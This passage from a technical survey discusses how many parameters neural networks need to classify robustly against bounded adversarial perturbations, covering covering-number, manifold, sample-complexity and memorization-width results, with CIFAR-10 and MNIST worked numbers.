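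The trained network has clean error and robust training error close to zero, but its robust test error is at least about one half. A new example contains noise that the network has not memorized, and the attack leaves too little signal to determine the label. Learning more of the signal would have solved the problem, but once the network has memorized the training noise, doing so barely lowers the loss.

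Li and Li's simulation shows the three stages with 20 training examples and two patches of 100 coordinates. The network reached 100% training accuracy with and without the attack. Its test accuracy was 98.5% without the attack and 17.5% with it. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation sets both α and δ to 10. This lets the adversary erase the signal completely, and then no classifier can do better than guessing on new examples.

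### Larger models under adversarial training

Li and Li also trained convolutional networks of different sizes on MNIST images, with δ = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, by enlarging a very small network by factors of up to 16. The three smallest versions reached 11.7% robust training accuracy, because adversarial training made them predict the same digit for every image. Ordinary training of these networks gave accurate classifiers. Robust training accuracy rose to 99.3% at 12 times the original size and 99.5% at 16 times.

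On CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255, multiplying the width of a 34-layer residual network by 1, 2, 5 and 10 gave robust training accuracies of 64.19%, 79.82%, 97.37% and 99.57%.

Fitting the training set robustly thus takes a larger network than fitting it without an adversary, as the second view predicts. But the two widest CIFAR-10 networks can fit nearly every attacked training image, so their remaining errors are failures to generalize. Li and Li report that as the model grows, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack stays large at first and then gradually shrinks. Size may therefore still matter after the training error has almost vanished, even though more capacity also makes memorization easier.

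### Too few examples

A training set may not contain enough information to find the robust rule. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for two Gaussian classes centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d and the noise in each coordinate can be as large as order d^(1/4). One example is enough to learn a rule with low clean error, but for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, every learning algorithm needs at least order √d/log d examples to do much better than guessing under attack. Order √d examples are enough.

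For instance, let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let the noise have standard deviation 5. A linear rule whose weight vector is a single training example multiplied by its label has a clean error of about 0.005%. An ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.3 raises the error to about 80%, because it can exploit the noise in all 10,000 weights. With θ itself as the weight vector, the error is negligible even under attack. This robust rule has d parameters, so network size is not the obstacle here.

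Gaussian classes overlap slightly, but Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri found a similar gap for separated data. They consider distributions on which some linear rule has zero robust error, so d + 1 parameters are enough. For a large family of these distributions, any algorithm that learns a linear rule from N examples has an expected robust error of at least order d/N, while the rule with the widest margin has a clean error of order 1/N. Ignoring constants, reaching 1% error with d = 784 takes at least 78,400 examples for robust error, compared with 100 for clean error. When δ is much smaller than the distance between the classes, they give an algorithm whose robust error is also of order 1/N, so the gap disappears. This exception may be the more relevant case for images, because the measured distances between image classes are several times δ, although nobody has shown that a linear rule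 is robust on images.

A problem can require both more data and a larger network. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* proves, for two-layer networks and clean accuracy, that some distributions that require a width of at least W₀ also require at least on the order of W₀ training examples. With fewer examples, every network that minimizes the training loss generalizes poorly. On such distributions, it would be hard to tell a lack of data from a lack of capacity in an experiment.

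### Too little computing time

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust rule exists, a learner with unlimited computing time needs relatively few examples to find one. They then constructed a task that a linear rule solves when there is no adversary, but that efficient statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data, cannot learn robustly. The robust rule depends on hidden directions in the input space. A network of polynomial size can project the input onto these directions and compute the label from the result, so a small robust network exists but is hard to find.

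By contrast, in the example that Bubeck, Lee and colleagues based on a pseudorandom generator, no small network is accurate even on clean data if the generator is secure against polynomial-size circuits.

Degwekar and colleagues give examples of both kinds. For their noisy codewords, no small robust network exists under their cryptographic assumption, so that example belongs with the second view. In another of their tasks, an efficient rule is robust to large perturbations, but learning it from data would mean breaking a cryptographic scheme. A network of polynomial size can simulate this rule, so the only obstacle is learning it. This task is hard to learn as long as one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption of cryptography.

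Images probably don't resemble such a task, since nobody has hidden a secret key in them. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse: any task with an efficient robust rule that is hard to learn can be used to build cryptographic tools such as one-way functions. If robust image classification were hard for this reason, photographs would provide a new way to build these tools.

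## Does low-dimensional data remove the exponential cost?

The exponential lower bounds hold for data spread over a whole d-dimensional cube. Photographs fill very little of such a cube, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. A network that must be robust only near such images may need far fewer parameters. How many fewer depends first on how many parameters robustness requires when the data may lie anywhere in the cube.

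### A grid over the whole cube

For any two classes in [0, 1]ᵈ that are at least 2ε apart, Theorem 3.3 of Li and colleagues provides a ReLU network with

Õ(((1 − ρ)ε)^(−d))

parameters and zero robust error against an adversary of radius δ = ρε. The quantity (1 − ρ)ε is simply ε − δ.

The proof approximates the distance classifier f, which has Lipschitz constant 1/ε. At every attacked point, f still has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 − ρ, so any network that differs from f by less than 1 − ρ also has the right sign there. The proof builds such a network by laying a grid with spacing h over the cube and interpolating between the values of f at the grid points. Every input lies in a cell whose corners are at most h away, so the interpolation error is at most h/ε, which is below 1 − ρ when h < ε − δ.

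For CIFAR-10, where 2ε = 0.212 and δ = 0.031, the grid spacing h must be below 0.075. That takes 15 grid points along each of 3,072 axes, or about 10³⁶¹³ points. Even the lower bound for freely labelled grid points is about 10¹⁰³³ parameters, so a network that handles the worst case would be too large to build.

### What depth and smoothness save

Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, does the interpolation with one "spike" per grid point, a piecewise linear function that is 1 at its own grid point and 0 at all others. If the grid has spacing 1 and the point is at the origin, the spike is

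σ(1 + min(0, x₁, …, x_d) − max(0, x₁, …, x_d)),

which in one dimension is the triangle σ(1 − |x|). The network multiplies each spike by the value of f at its grid point and adds the results. The depth does not depend on the size of the grid, and with W parameters the error is of order W^(−1/d). Halving the error multiplies the size by 2ᵈ.

Any ReLU architecture that can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 to within a small error e needs a size exponential in d. These functions include sums of separate bumps of height 2e, each pointing up or down. About (1/(4e))ᵈ bumps fit into the cube, and at the top of each one the network must have the same sign as the bump. The architecture can therefore produce every labelling of the tops. For an architecture with W weights and depth L, the VC bound of Bartlett and colleagues then implies that WL log W must be at least of order e^(−d).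 At fixed depth, W has to be almost e^(−d). If L grows in proportion to W, this argument only rules out sizes below about e^(−d/2).

Yarotsky shows that very deep networks of width 2d + 10 reach this smaller size. They compute a coarse interpolation, then correct it patch by patch. For each patch, the digits of a single weight encode the shape of the remaining error, and the deep part of the network decodes them. The weights can't depend continuously on the target function, because any continuous choice of weights can achieve only the slower rate.

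Smoother targets are cheaper. In the earlier paper on error bounds, Yarotsky puts a Taylor polynomial in place of the single value at each grid point. If the target has s bounded derivatives, the error of these polynomials is of order hˢ, so a coarser grid is enough and the number of parameters falls to about e^(−d/s). The polynomials need multiplication, which the network gets from squaring through xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, settles how depth and smoothness combine: a network of width N and depth L can achieve an error of order (N²L² log N)^(−s/d), and none can do better if its weights grow at most polynomially with its width. For d = 20 and an error of 0.1, with constants dropped, this gives:

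| Target function | Parameters at fixed depth | Parameters in a very deep, narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Four bounded derivatives | 10⁵ | about 300 |

The rates in the last row describe an error that shrinks while d stays fixed, but in robust classification the tolerated error is fixed and d is large, so constants matter a great deal. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021) gives explicit constants, with a factor of 131√d in front of the error and a factor of 3^(d+3) in the width. Solving for the depth raises 131√d to the power d/2. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a very deep network's depth is then about 311ᵈ, compared with 15ᵈ grid points for plain interpolation. With these constants, depth helps only if ε − δ is below about 1/7,300. Nagler's construction replaces the factor 3^(d+3) with a polynomial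 in d, but the constant in front of its error is also raised to a power that depends on d.

Depth can still help at a fixed distance between the classes. On a grid of freely labelled points, a deep network can round each coordinate to its grid value, compute the index of the grid position and read the label from the digits of its weights. The network's size is then roughly the square root of the number of positions, which is about the lower bound.

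Smoothness doesn't help on such a grid, because it saves parameters only if the derivatives stay small. Where neighbouring points have different labels, the target must change sign within a distance of 2ε, so its sth derivatives reach order 1/εˢ. Rescaling the function until these derivatives are at most 1 also shrinks the tolerated error to order εˢ. The formula then gives (εˢ)^(−d/s) = ε^(−d), the same as for Lipschitz functions.

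When the accuracy is fixed, adding a second hidden layer can matter more than adding any later one. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) construct functions on the unit ball whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with d. Networks with two hidden layers can approximate these functions with polynomially many parameters, but networks with one need exponentially many units or exponentially large weights to get the error below 0.05. The inputs cluster around exponentially many separate points, as in the grid datasets. For inputs spread uniformly over the cube, Safran and colleagues cite a result by Hsu and coauthors that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function with such a Lipschitz constant to a fixed average error. But a small average error does not protect against an adversary, who looks for the worst point near each input.

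### One ball indicator per patch of data

A grid over the whole cube uses nearly all its parameters on regions without data. A network can instead place ball indicators only where there are data.

Choose M data points c₁, …, c_M, the centres, so that every data point is within η of some centre, with η < 2(ε − δ). Let Iⱼ be the ball indicator that equals 1 within δ + η of cⱼ and 0 beyond 2ε − δ. The condition on η makes the first radius smaller than the second. With yⱼ as the label of cⱼ, set

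f(x) = Σ yⱼ Iⱼ(x).

The adversary can move any data point with label +1 by up to δ. Some centre lies within η of the original point, and it has the same label because points of the other class are at least 2ε away. The moved point is within δ + η of this centre, so the centre's indicator contributes 1. Every centre with label −1 is still at least 2ε − δ away and contributes nothing, so f ≥ 1. By symmetry, f ≤ −1 for attacked points of the other class. The network therefore has zero robust error on the whole data set, not just on a training sample. When distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, it has O(dM) nonzero parameters. The smallest possible M is the covering number of the data at radius η, with centres taken from the data.

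By the same proof, if the balls cover all but a fraction α of the distribution, the robust error is at most α, so rare outliers don't need their own balls. The proof also works if the balls cover only one class, in which case the network adds up that class's indicators and subtracts ½.

For the CIFAR-10 figures, 2(ε − δ) = 0.15, so η = 0.14 is allowed. If one class fills a k-dimensional unit cube and the other fills a parallel copy 0.212 away in another coordinate, covering one class takes 4ᵏ balls of radius 0.14 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each ball is a cube of side 0.28, so four are needed along each of the k axes. If both classes instead lie inside the same k-dimensional cube, however they are arranged, we can cut the cube into 7ᵏ cells of side 1/7 and pick one data point in every occupied cell as a centre. These centres suffice because two points in the same cell are at most 0.143 apart.

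| k | Fewest parameters for the hardest labels | Balls if one class fills a cube | Balls that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 500 | 1.0 million | 280 million |
| 20 | 1.2 million | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | 3 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The second column comes from counting labelings of the 5ᵏ grid points that fit into the cube. With d = 3,072, each ball requires about 31,000 nonzero parameters, though if the k coordinates that vary are known in advance, the network can leave out the others.

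So the exponent is k instead of d. At k = 10 the ball network is large but imaginable, and at k = 30 it is too large to build. But the covering number gives only an upper bound on the required network size, sometimes a very loose one. For the two parallel cubes, a single threshold on the coordinate that separates them is just as robust and needs only d + 1 parameters.

Balls in the ℓ2 norm are round, and a single hidden layer is a poor choice for approximating a sum of their indicators. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2022) proves that, under certain heavy-tailed distributions, one layer of nonlinear units needs exponential width to approximate the indicator of a ball with squared error below order 1/d⁴. If the output passes through one more nonlinear unit, polynomial width is enough, and gradient descent finds suitable weights.

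### Data on a curved surface

Real data are unlikely to fill a flat cube. The usual model is a k-dimensional manifold, a surface that looks like flat k-dimensional space up close, such as a curve (k = 1) or a curved sheet (k = 2).

Theorem 5.5 of Li and colleagues concerns two classes on such a manifold, at least 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Under a technical condition on how patches of the manifold fit together, it provides a network with zero robust error and

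Õ((√d/(ε − δ))^k̃) parameters, where k̃ = O(k log d).

The construction splits the manifold into patches and projects each one onto k̃ random directions, which nearly preserves the ℓ2 distances between its points. Within each projected patch, the network interpolates the distance classifier on a grid as before. It then combines these interpolations using smooth weights that sum to 1. The factor √d arises because the projection preserves ℓ2 distances, while the classes are separated in ℓ∞.

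This factor makes the bound very large. For the CIFAR-10 figures, √d/(ε − δ) is about 740. Even if k̃ were as small as k, the bound for k = 10 would be about 5 × 10²⁸, far more than the ball network needs for a flat cube.

The Õ notation also hides the number of patches, which grows with the volume of the manifold. The covering number grows with the volume too, so a small k alone does not guarantee a small network. A curve has k = 1, but a long enough curve can pass through every point of a d-dimensional grid. If the data sit at those points with arbitrary labels, the network needs size exponential in d.

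The converse result, Theorem 5.8, applies to manifolds whose curvature is non-negative in a certain averaged sense (Ricci curvature). It states that such a manifold contains two classes, 2ε apart, for which every network with fewer than order

(2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2)

parameters has robust error at least Cμ under every μ-balanced distribution. As with the grid, the idea is to fit many points onto the manifold at distance 2ε and label them freely. The theorem must also assume that the manifold is large enough, because one with a diameter below 2ε has no room for two classes.

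Li and colleagues' formula does not give a useful number for CIFAR-10 at the intrinsic dimensions considered here. The bound grows with k only when 2ε√(d/k) is below 1, which for the CIFAR-10 figures means k above about 138. For smaller k, the formula gives less than one parameter. For data in a flat cube, the count behind the table is much stronger and is exponential in k from the start, so Li and colleagues are right that the worst case remains exponential in k.

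### Perturbations that leave the surface

In Theorem 5.5, Li and colleagues require the adversary to stay on the manifold, but a real attacker has no reason to do so. Changing pixels independently produces images that no camera would take, and the theorem does not restrict how the network classifies them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, regard perturbations off the data surface as a main source of adversarial examples. A classifier can be correct everywhere on a k-dimensional surface but wrong at points just off it, in any of the d − k directions perpendicular to the surface. To be robust, it must be correct throughout the tube of points within δ of the surface, which has dimension d however small k is.

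They also argue that adversarial training covers the tube badly, because it only deals with balls of radius δ around training points. For example, if the data lie on a flat 10-dimensional unit cube in 784 dimensions, about a million training points in a regular pattern put every data point within 0.4 of a training point in the ℓ2 norm. By their volume formula, balls of radius 1 around these training points still fill less than 0.004% of the tube of radius 1. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. A point there is almost a full radius from the cube, so a small distance along the cube from a training point puts it outside that training point's ball.

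By the triangle inequality, balls of radius 1.4 contain the whole tube. The ball network uses this fact, since its indicators equal 1 up to radius δ + η instead of δ. The proof covers perturbations in any direction, so the covering bound holds for those that leave the surface, with no additional parameters. For the CIFAR-10 figures, the radius δ + η is 0.171, which is larger than ε = 0.106. Balls of opposite classes can therefore overlap, but only where no attacked data point can reach.

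Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derive the same condition for the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies the whole tube correctly if every data point is within 2(ε − δ) of a training point of its class. A learner that guarantees correct labels only within ε of each training point needs a training point twice as close, within ε − δ. For two parallel flat pieces in the ℓ2 norm, they show that such a learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour rule, a factor of about 33,000 when k = 30.

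Letting the adversary move points off the surface therefore does not by itself require an exponentially large network, but it does make the right network much harder to learn from balls of radius δ.

### Smooth labels and tight clusters

Other structure in the data might reduce the required network size even when k is large. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, object that the exponential bound assumes nothing about how regular the labels are. They let p(x) be the probability that input x has the label +1, and assume that p has α bounded derivatives and always differs from ½ by more than ζ. Then there is a network with about ζ^(−d/α) + N parameters, up to a factor of log(1/ζ), that fits all N training points under attack and has a small robust error on new data. The first term counts the parameters used to approximate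 p, and the second counts those used to add one small bump per training point, much as in the memorizing network of Li and Li.

The first term is small when α is large compared with d. For images with d = 3,072 and ζ = 0.4, bringing ζ^(−d/α) down to a million takes about 200 bounded derivatives. The constants also depend on the size of the derivatives, which are very large for a function that changes from 0.9 to 0.1 across a narrow gap. The earlier objection to counting derivatives also applies here.

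The remaining conditions are also demanding. The density of the inputs must be bounded above and below on a region of positive volume, which excludes data on a low-dimensional surface. Any two training points, whatever their labels, must be more than 6δ apart. Shi and colleagues consider this realistic because in high dimensions the smallest distance between points can be close to its theoretical maximum. But duplicate images, such as the one Yang and colleagues found in SVHN, make that distance zero.

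Their robust error is small but not zero, because a network that fits every training point under attack also fits the mislabelled ones. It gives the wrong label throughout a cube of side 2δ around each mislabelled point. An adversary can push inputs into that cube from a surrounding cube of side 4δ, so the guaranteed robust error for such networks is larger than the clean error.

Clusters help more directly. If the data form m clusters, each less than 2(ε − δ) across, m balls cover them and O(md) parameters are enough, whatever the intrinsic dimension of each cluster. Frei and colleagues' network with one unit per cluster is the extreme case. However, the distances measured by Park and colleagues show that image classes are not that compact in pixel space.

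### How many dimensions do images have?

Li and colleagues take the intrinsic dimension of MNIST to be 10. They cite a 2016 study by Wang and coauthors that reduced the images from 784 pixel values to about 10 numbers using autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress their input and restore it.

If MNIST really were a flat 10-dimensional unit cube, a network of manageable size could classify it robustly. Its classes are 0.737 apart and δ is 0.1, so 2(ε − δ) = 0.537. Cells of side ½ are small enough, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 balls and a network with about 8 million nonzero parameters.

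The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule provides a check on this picture. Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from all training images of other classes, so when the rule misclassifies a test image, no training image is closer than 0.812. Park and colleagues measured an accuracy of 78.92%, so this is true of at least 21% of the test images. Suppose M patches, each less than 0.812 across, covered the distribution. With N training images, the chance that a new image falls into a patch without any training image is at most about M/(2.7N). For this chance to reach 21% with N = 60,000, M must be at least about 34,000. The flat cube would have needed only 1,024 patches, even though those patches were smaller.

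The same calculation for CIFAR-10 starts from an accuracy of 18.23%. At least 82% of the test images have no training image within 0.22, and it takes more than 110,000 patches of that width to cover the distribution. Balls centred on the 50,000 training images with η = 0.14 would protect fewer than a fifth of the test images. Both patch counts are lower bounds, and the true numbers could be far higher.

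The covering number can be large even if an estimate of 10 dimensions is correct, because the surface can be long and strongly curved. Shifting a pen stroke by one pixel is a tiny movement along the surface of digit images, but it turns some black pixels white, which is an ℓ∞ distance of up to 1. A cover in pixel distance therefore needs a separate ball for the shifted digit. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it doesn't have to store each shifted copy separately and may be robust with far fewer parameters than an estimate based on the covering number.

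## What a finite training set costs

Covering every image that might occur may take more balls than any network could represent, but covering N training images never takes more than N balls. Robust memorization, which requires robustness only on the training set, can therefore be achieved with a much smaller network. Below, a network size is enough if it works for every dataset of N points, and necessary if there is a dataset of N points for which no smaller network works. The running example uses the dimensions of CIFAR-10, N = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Distances are in the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise.

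### Memorizing without an adversary

By the VC bound from the background section, ordinary memorization needs at least order √N parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that this is also enough, up to logarithmic factors. Their network has width 12, depth about √N, and about √N + d parameters. The d term is there because the first unit needs a weight for every input coordinate.

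That first unit projects all points onto a line and stretches the line until any two points are at least 2 apart. Rounding down then gives each point its own whole number. The next layers divide the line into about √(N log N) intervals with √(N/log N) points each. For each interval, the weights store two long numbers, one made by joining the binary digits of the points' positions and the other by joining those of their labels. The remaining layers use the repeated hat function to read the digits of one position at a time. When a position matches the input's, the network outputs the corresponding label.

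In the example there are about 880 intervals with 57 points each. If the longest image vector is ten times the smallest distance between two images, each position takes 45 bits, so a single weight has to hold about 2,500 bits. Ordinary weights have 32 bits or fewer. Vardi and colleagues prove that this precision is unavoidable, since a network with N^(1−a) parameters, for a between 0 and ½, needs weights of about Nᵃ bits. With 32-bit weights, memorizing 50,000 arbitrary yes-or-no labels takes at least 1,563 parameters.

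The network doesn't have to be so narrow. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, consider N points in the unit ball, at least s apart, with C possible labels and d fixed. They construct networks of adjustable width W and depth L with

W²L² log W = O(N(log(1/s) + log C)).

Up to logarithms, the product of width W and depth L must therefore be about √N. A fully connected network has about W²L parameters, which is then about N/L, so deeper networks need fewer parameters. In the example, ignoring constants and logarithms, 224 layers of width 1 have 224 parameters, while 15 layers of width 15 have about 3,400. Yang and Yang also prove lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors when 1/s grows polynomially with N. If s is exponentially small in N, the network needs on the order of N parameters.

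### Why these networks are fragile

The projection onto a line destroys robustness. Suppose the 50,000 points lie in a ball of radius 1 and are all at least 1 apart. Their projections lie on a segment of length 2, so neighbours on the line are on average at most 0.00004 apart. If two such neighbours have different labels, an adversary can move each point by 0.00002 along the direction of the line and make their projections coincide. The rest of the network then receives the same number for both and must give them the same label. With ε = ½, a perturbation of this size corresponds to ρ = 0.00004.

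The construction of Vardi and colleagues allows for even smaller gaps. With about N²/2 pairs of points, the line may be almost perpendicular to the difference between the two points of some pair. Their proof guarantees only gaps of order s/(N²√d) before stretching, which is about a hundred-billionth of s in the example.

### One ball per training point

The direct way to memorize a training set robustly is to give each training point its own ball indicator. Li and colleagues do this in their Theorem 2.2 for two classes in the unit ball, in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, using Õ(Nd) parameters, for ρ below ½.

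Their indicator approximates the squared distance to the training point, raises it to a high power, multiplies it by a large constant, adds 1 and takes the reciprocal. The result is above ¾ within δ of the point and below 1/(2N) outside a larger ball. The network multiplies each indicator by 4, adds them up over the positive training points and subtracts 5/2. At an attacked positive point, the output is at least 3 − 5/2 = ½. At an attacked negative point, the scaled indicators sum to at most 2, so the output is at most −½. The ball indicator from the background section could replace this one. It uses a simple cut-off instead of the power and the reciprocal, and works for every ρ below 1.

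Li and colleagues place all the indicators side by side, which makes the network Õ(Nd) units wide. They suggest that, if their bound is tight, this could explain why wider networks are easier to train robustly. But a tight bound on the number of parameters would not mean the network has to be wide, because it can instead evaluate the indicators one after another.

Yu and colleagues do this. In each layer, d units carry the input forward, while others compute the next indicator and keep the largest value found so far. The network has width 3d + 1, depth 2N + 1 and (N − 1)(12d + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters. It works in the ℓ∞ norm for any number of classes and any ρ below 1. They call this optimal robust memorization. In the example, the network has 1.84 billion nonzero parameters. Counting zeros, it has several trillion, because its layers are thousands of units wide but sparsely connected.

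For two classes, Yu and colleagues also construct a network whose weights stay moderate as ρ approaches 1. The construction controls the network's Lipschitz constant and uses O(Nd log d) nonzero parameters.

A single hidden layer also suffices if it is wide enough, since such networks can approximate any continuous function. Without an adversary, N hidden units are always enough to classify N training points, but Yu and colleagues show that robust classification sometimes takes more when N is greater than nine and there are at least five classes.

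Yu and colleagues prove their NP-hardness result for networks of depth 2 and width 2 by starting from a version of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. They translate each formula into a dataset that a network of this size can memorize robustly exactly when the formula is satisfiable. They leave open whether robust memorization is also NP-hard for larger fixed architectures. Even for ordinary memorization, existing hardness proofs cover only small networks.

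### How many labels two points can fix

Theorem 2.3 of Li and colleagues gives a lower bound of order √(Nd) on the number of parameters, about 12,400 in the example with constants dropped. It relies on a proof by Gao and colleagues that networks able to memorize any N points robustly have VC dimension at least of order Nd. The bound fails when ρ is tiny, although Li and colleagues state it without a condition on ρ. Kim and colleagues show that about √N + d parameters are enough in that case, which is less than √(Nd) when d is large but well below N. They also work out how the bound depends on ρ.

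A robust network must give the same label to the entire ball around a training point, which can fix the labels of many other points. Suppose we want e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1) to have the labels +1, −1 and +1, and we train a network on just two points, (1, −1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, 1, −1) with label −1. The training points are 2√3 apart, so ε = √3. Both e₁ and e₃ are at distance √2 from the first training point, and e₂ is at distance √2 from the second. If δ is at least √2, so that ρ is at least √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, a robust network must give all three points the desired labels. (This includes points on the edge of a ball because the network is continuous.) Changing the signs of the coordinates in the two training points produces any other labeling.

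In k dimensions, two training points fix k labels once ρ reaches √(1 − 1/k). With N/2 such pairs placed far apart, the networks must be able to produce every labeling of kN/2 points. For ρ up to √(1 − 1/d), the number of parameters is therefore at least of order

√(N/(1 − ρ²)).

At ρ = 0.3 this is only 5% more than √N, and at ρ = 0.99 it is seven times √N. The factor reaches √d only at ρ = √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for d = 3,072. So for the moderate values of ρ that matter in practice, counting labelings gives nearly the same bound for robust memorization as for ordinary memorization.

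### A projection that keeps neighborhoods apart

The network's width gives a stronger lower bound, because later layers cannot separate inputs that the first layer maps to the same point. Yu and colleagues proved that in the ℓ∞ norm, when N is at least d + 1, there is a dataset of N points and a radius below ε for which no network narrower than d is robust. They also found that for any ρ, however small, some dataset requires width d, but this result does not give the number of points such a dataset must contain.

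Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied how the necessary width depends on N. They show that for widths below d, a robustness radius that doesn't shrink as N grows requires a width of order log N, and that such a width is enough if the radius is small. (They write δ for the full distance 2ε and σ for the adversary's radius, so their σ/δ is ρ/2.)

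To get below width d, the first layer must project the data into fewer dimensions. The standard tool for this is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which provides a linear map into order log N dimensions that nearly preserves the distances between N points. But preserving the distances between the data points does not preserve the distances between their neighborhoods. Egosi and colleagues give an example of the following kind. The map

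(a, b, c) ↦ (a − 10b, c)

sends (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0), so the two points stay exactly 1 apart. But if an adversary moves the first point by 0.1 to (0, −0.1, 0), its image is also (1, 0). The map keeps the points apart but stretches the balls around them until they overlap.

Egosi and colleagues therefore require a map that keeps every attacked version of a point apart from every attacked version of any point with a different label. They obtain one by projecting orthogonally onto a k-dimensional subspace and then rescaling. The projection never lengthens a vector, so it maps a ball of radius δ into a ball of radius δ. But it also shortens the distances between points, typically to about √(k/d) of their original length.

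A random subspace may shorten some distances much more than that. For a given pair of points, the probability that the projection shortens their distance by a further factor t is roughly of order tᵏ. There are fewer than N² pairs, so if t is below N^(−2/k), up to a constant, some subspace shortens no pair's distance by that further factor. The projected balls then stay disjoint as long as ρ is below order √(k/d) · N^(−2/k).

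After the projection, the network needs one ball indicator per training point, as before, but only in k dimensions. Including six extra units for the calculations, the result of Egosi and colleagues is that width k suffices if

ρ ≤ 0.15 · √((k − 6)/d) · N^(−2/(k−6)).

At width 12 in the example, this allows a ρ of about 0.0002, and a thousand times as many points would reduce that ρ tenfold. Width 46 is enough for ρ = 0.01, but the formula requires a width of almost 1,400 for ρ = 0.1 and more than d dimensions for ρ above 0.15. Egosi and colleagues have a separate construction of width d + 6 that covers every ρ below 1.

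In the other direction, they construct a dataset of N points that no network of width k can memorize robustly if ρ exceeds 4,832 · N^(−2/k). Each class has half of the points, and the two classes lie on concentric spheres in k + 1 dimensions. The N²/4 differences between points of different classes cover all directions so densely that, for any map into k dimensions, some pair of points from different classes can be perturbed so that both map to the same point. The constant is so large that, for width 12, the bound exceeds 1 and therefore rules out nothing until N is above 10²².

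The two results leave a gap of order √(d/k) in the possible radius, and Egosi and colleagues ask whether the radius has to depend on d. Kim and colleagues give a short argument that it does.

### The first layer must have at least ρ²d units

Kim and colleagues prove that, for some dataset, the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) units. One such dataset, with N = d + 1 points, consists of the origin with one label and the d standard basis vectors e₁, …, e_d with the other. Each basis vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so ε = ½ and δ = ρ/2.

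Let the first layer have m units and weight matrix W. If Wx = Wx′ for two inputs, the whole network gives them the same output. The adversary can move both eⱼ and the origin by up to δ, so the difference between the two attacked points can be any vector within 2δ = ρ of eⱼ. If W sends any of these vectors to zero, the network fails. The null space Z of W, the set of vectors that W sends to zero, must therefore be at least ρ away from every eⱼ.

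The dimension of Z is at least d − m. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto Z. The squared lengths of Pe₁, …, Pe_d add up to the dimension of Z, so some Peⱼ has squared length at least (d − m)/d. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from eⱼ to Z is at most 1 − (d − m)/d = m/d. The distance itself must be at least ρ, so ρ² ≤ m/d, and therefore m ≥ ρ²d.

If N is larger, adding the points 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, with the same label as the basis vectors, leaves ε unchanged. If N is smaller, the same argument with the first N − 1 basis vectors gives ρ²(N − 1).

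For d = 4 and a single unit that adds up the coordinates, the bound allows ρ up to ½. At ρ = ½, the perturbation radius is δ = ¼, so the adversary can subtract ⅛ from every coordinate of e₁ and add ⅛ to every coordinate of the origin, making both sums ½. For smaller ρ, a threshold at ½ separates the classes.

More generally, m units suffice for this dataset if each adds up its own group of d/m coordinates. An attack changes each sum by at most δ√(d/m), which is less than ½ when ρ < √(m/d). An attacked basis vector therefore gives one sum above ½, and the attacked origin gives none. So no better bound on the first layer is possible for this dataset.

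In the example with ρ = 0.1, ρ²d is 30.72, so the first layer needs at least 31 units. Each unit has 3,072 weights and a bias, so 31 units have 95,263 parameters. This is far more than the 224 given by √N, but still small for an image classifier.

### Upper bounds for every ρ

Kim and colleagues also give upper bounds for three ranges of ρ. Each bound includes an extra term of order d for the connections to the input. The last column omits this term, along with constants and logarithms.

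| Range of ρ | Sufficient number of parameters | Counting only nonzero parameters | Example with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, counting all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | Õ(√N) | Õ(√N) | 224 for ρ up to 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | Õ(N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2)), with a small error | Õ(N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2)), with a small error | 12,000 at ρ = 0.001 |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | Õ(N d² ρ⁴) | Õ(N d ρ²) | 5 × 10⁷ at ρ = 0.1 and 5 × 10¹¹ near ρ = 1 |

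In the lowest range, Kim and colleagues make the long-weight construction of Vardi and colleagues robust by first rounding away the perturbation. The network projects the data onto order log N dimensions and scales them so that points of different classes are at least as far apart as the diagonal of a unit grid cell. It then shifts them so that every ball lies inside a single cell. Such a shift exists because, in each coordinate, each point rules out only the shifts that would put it within 1/(3N) of a cell wall, so N points rule out at most two thirds of the shifts. The network numbers the cells and uses the method of Vardi and colleagues to memorize the label for each number. All perturbed versions of a point have the same cell number, so the perturbation never reaches the fragile part of the network.

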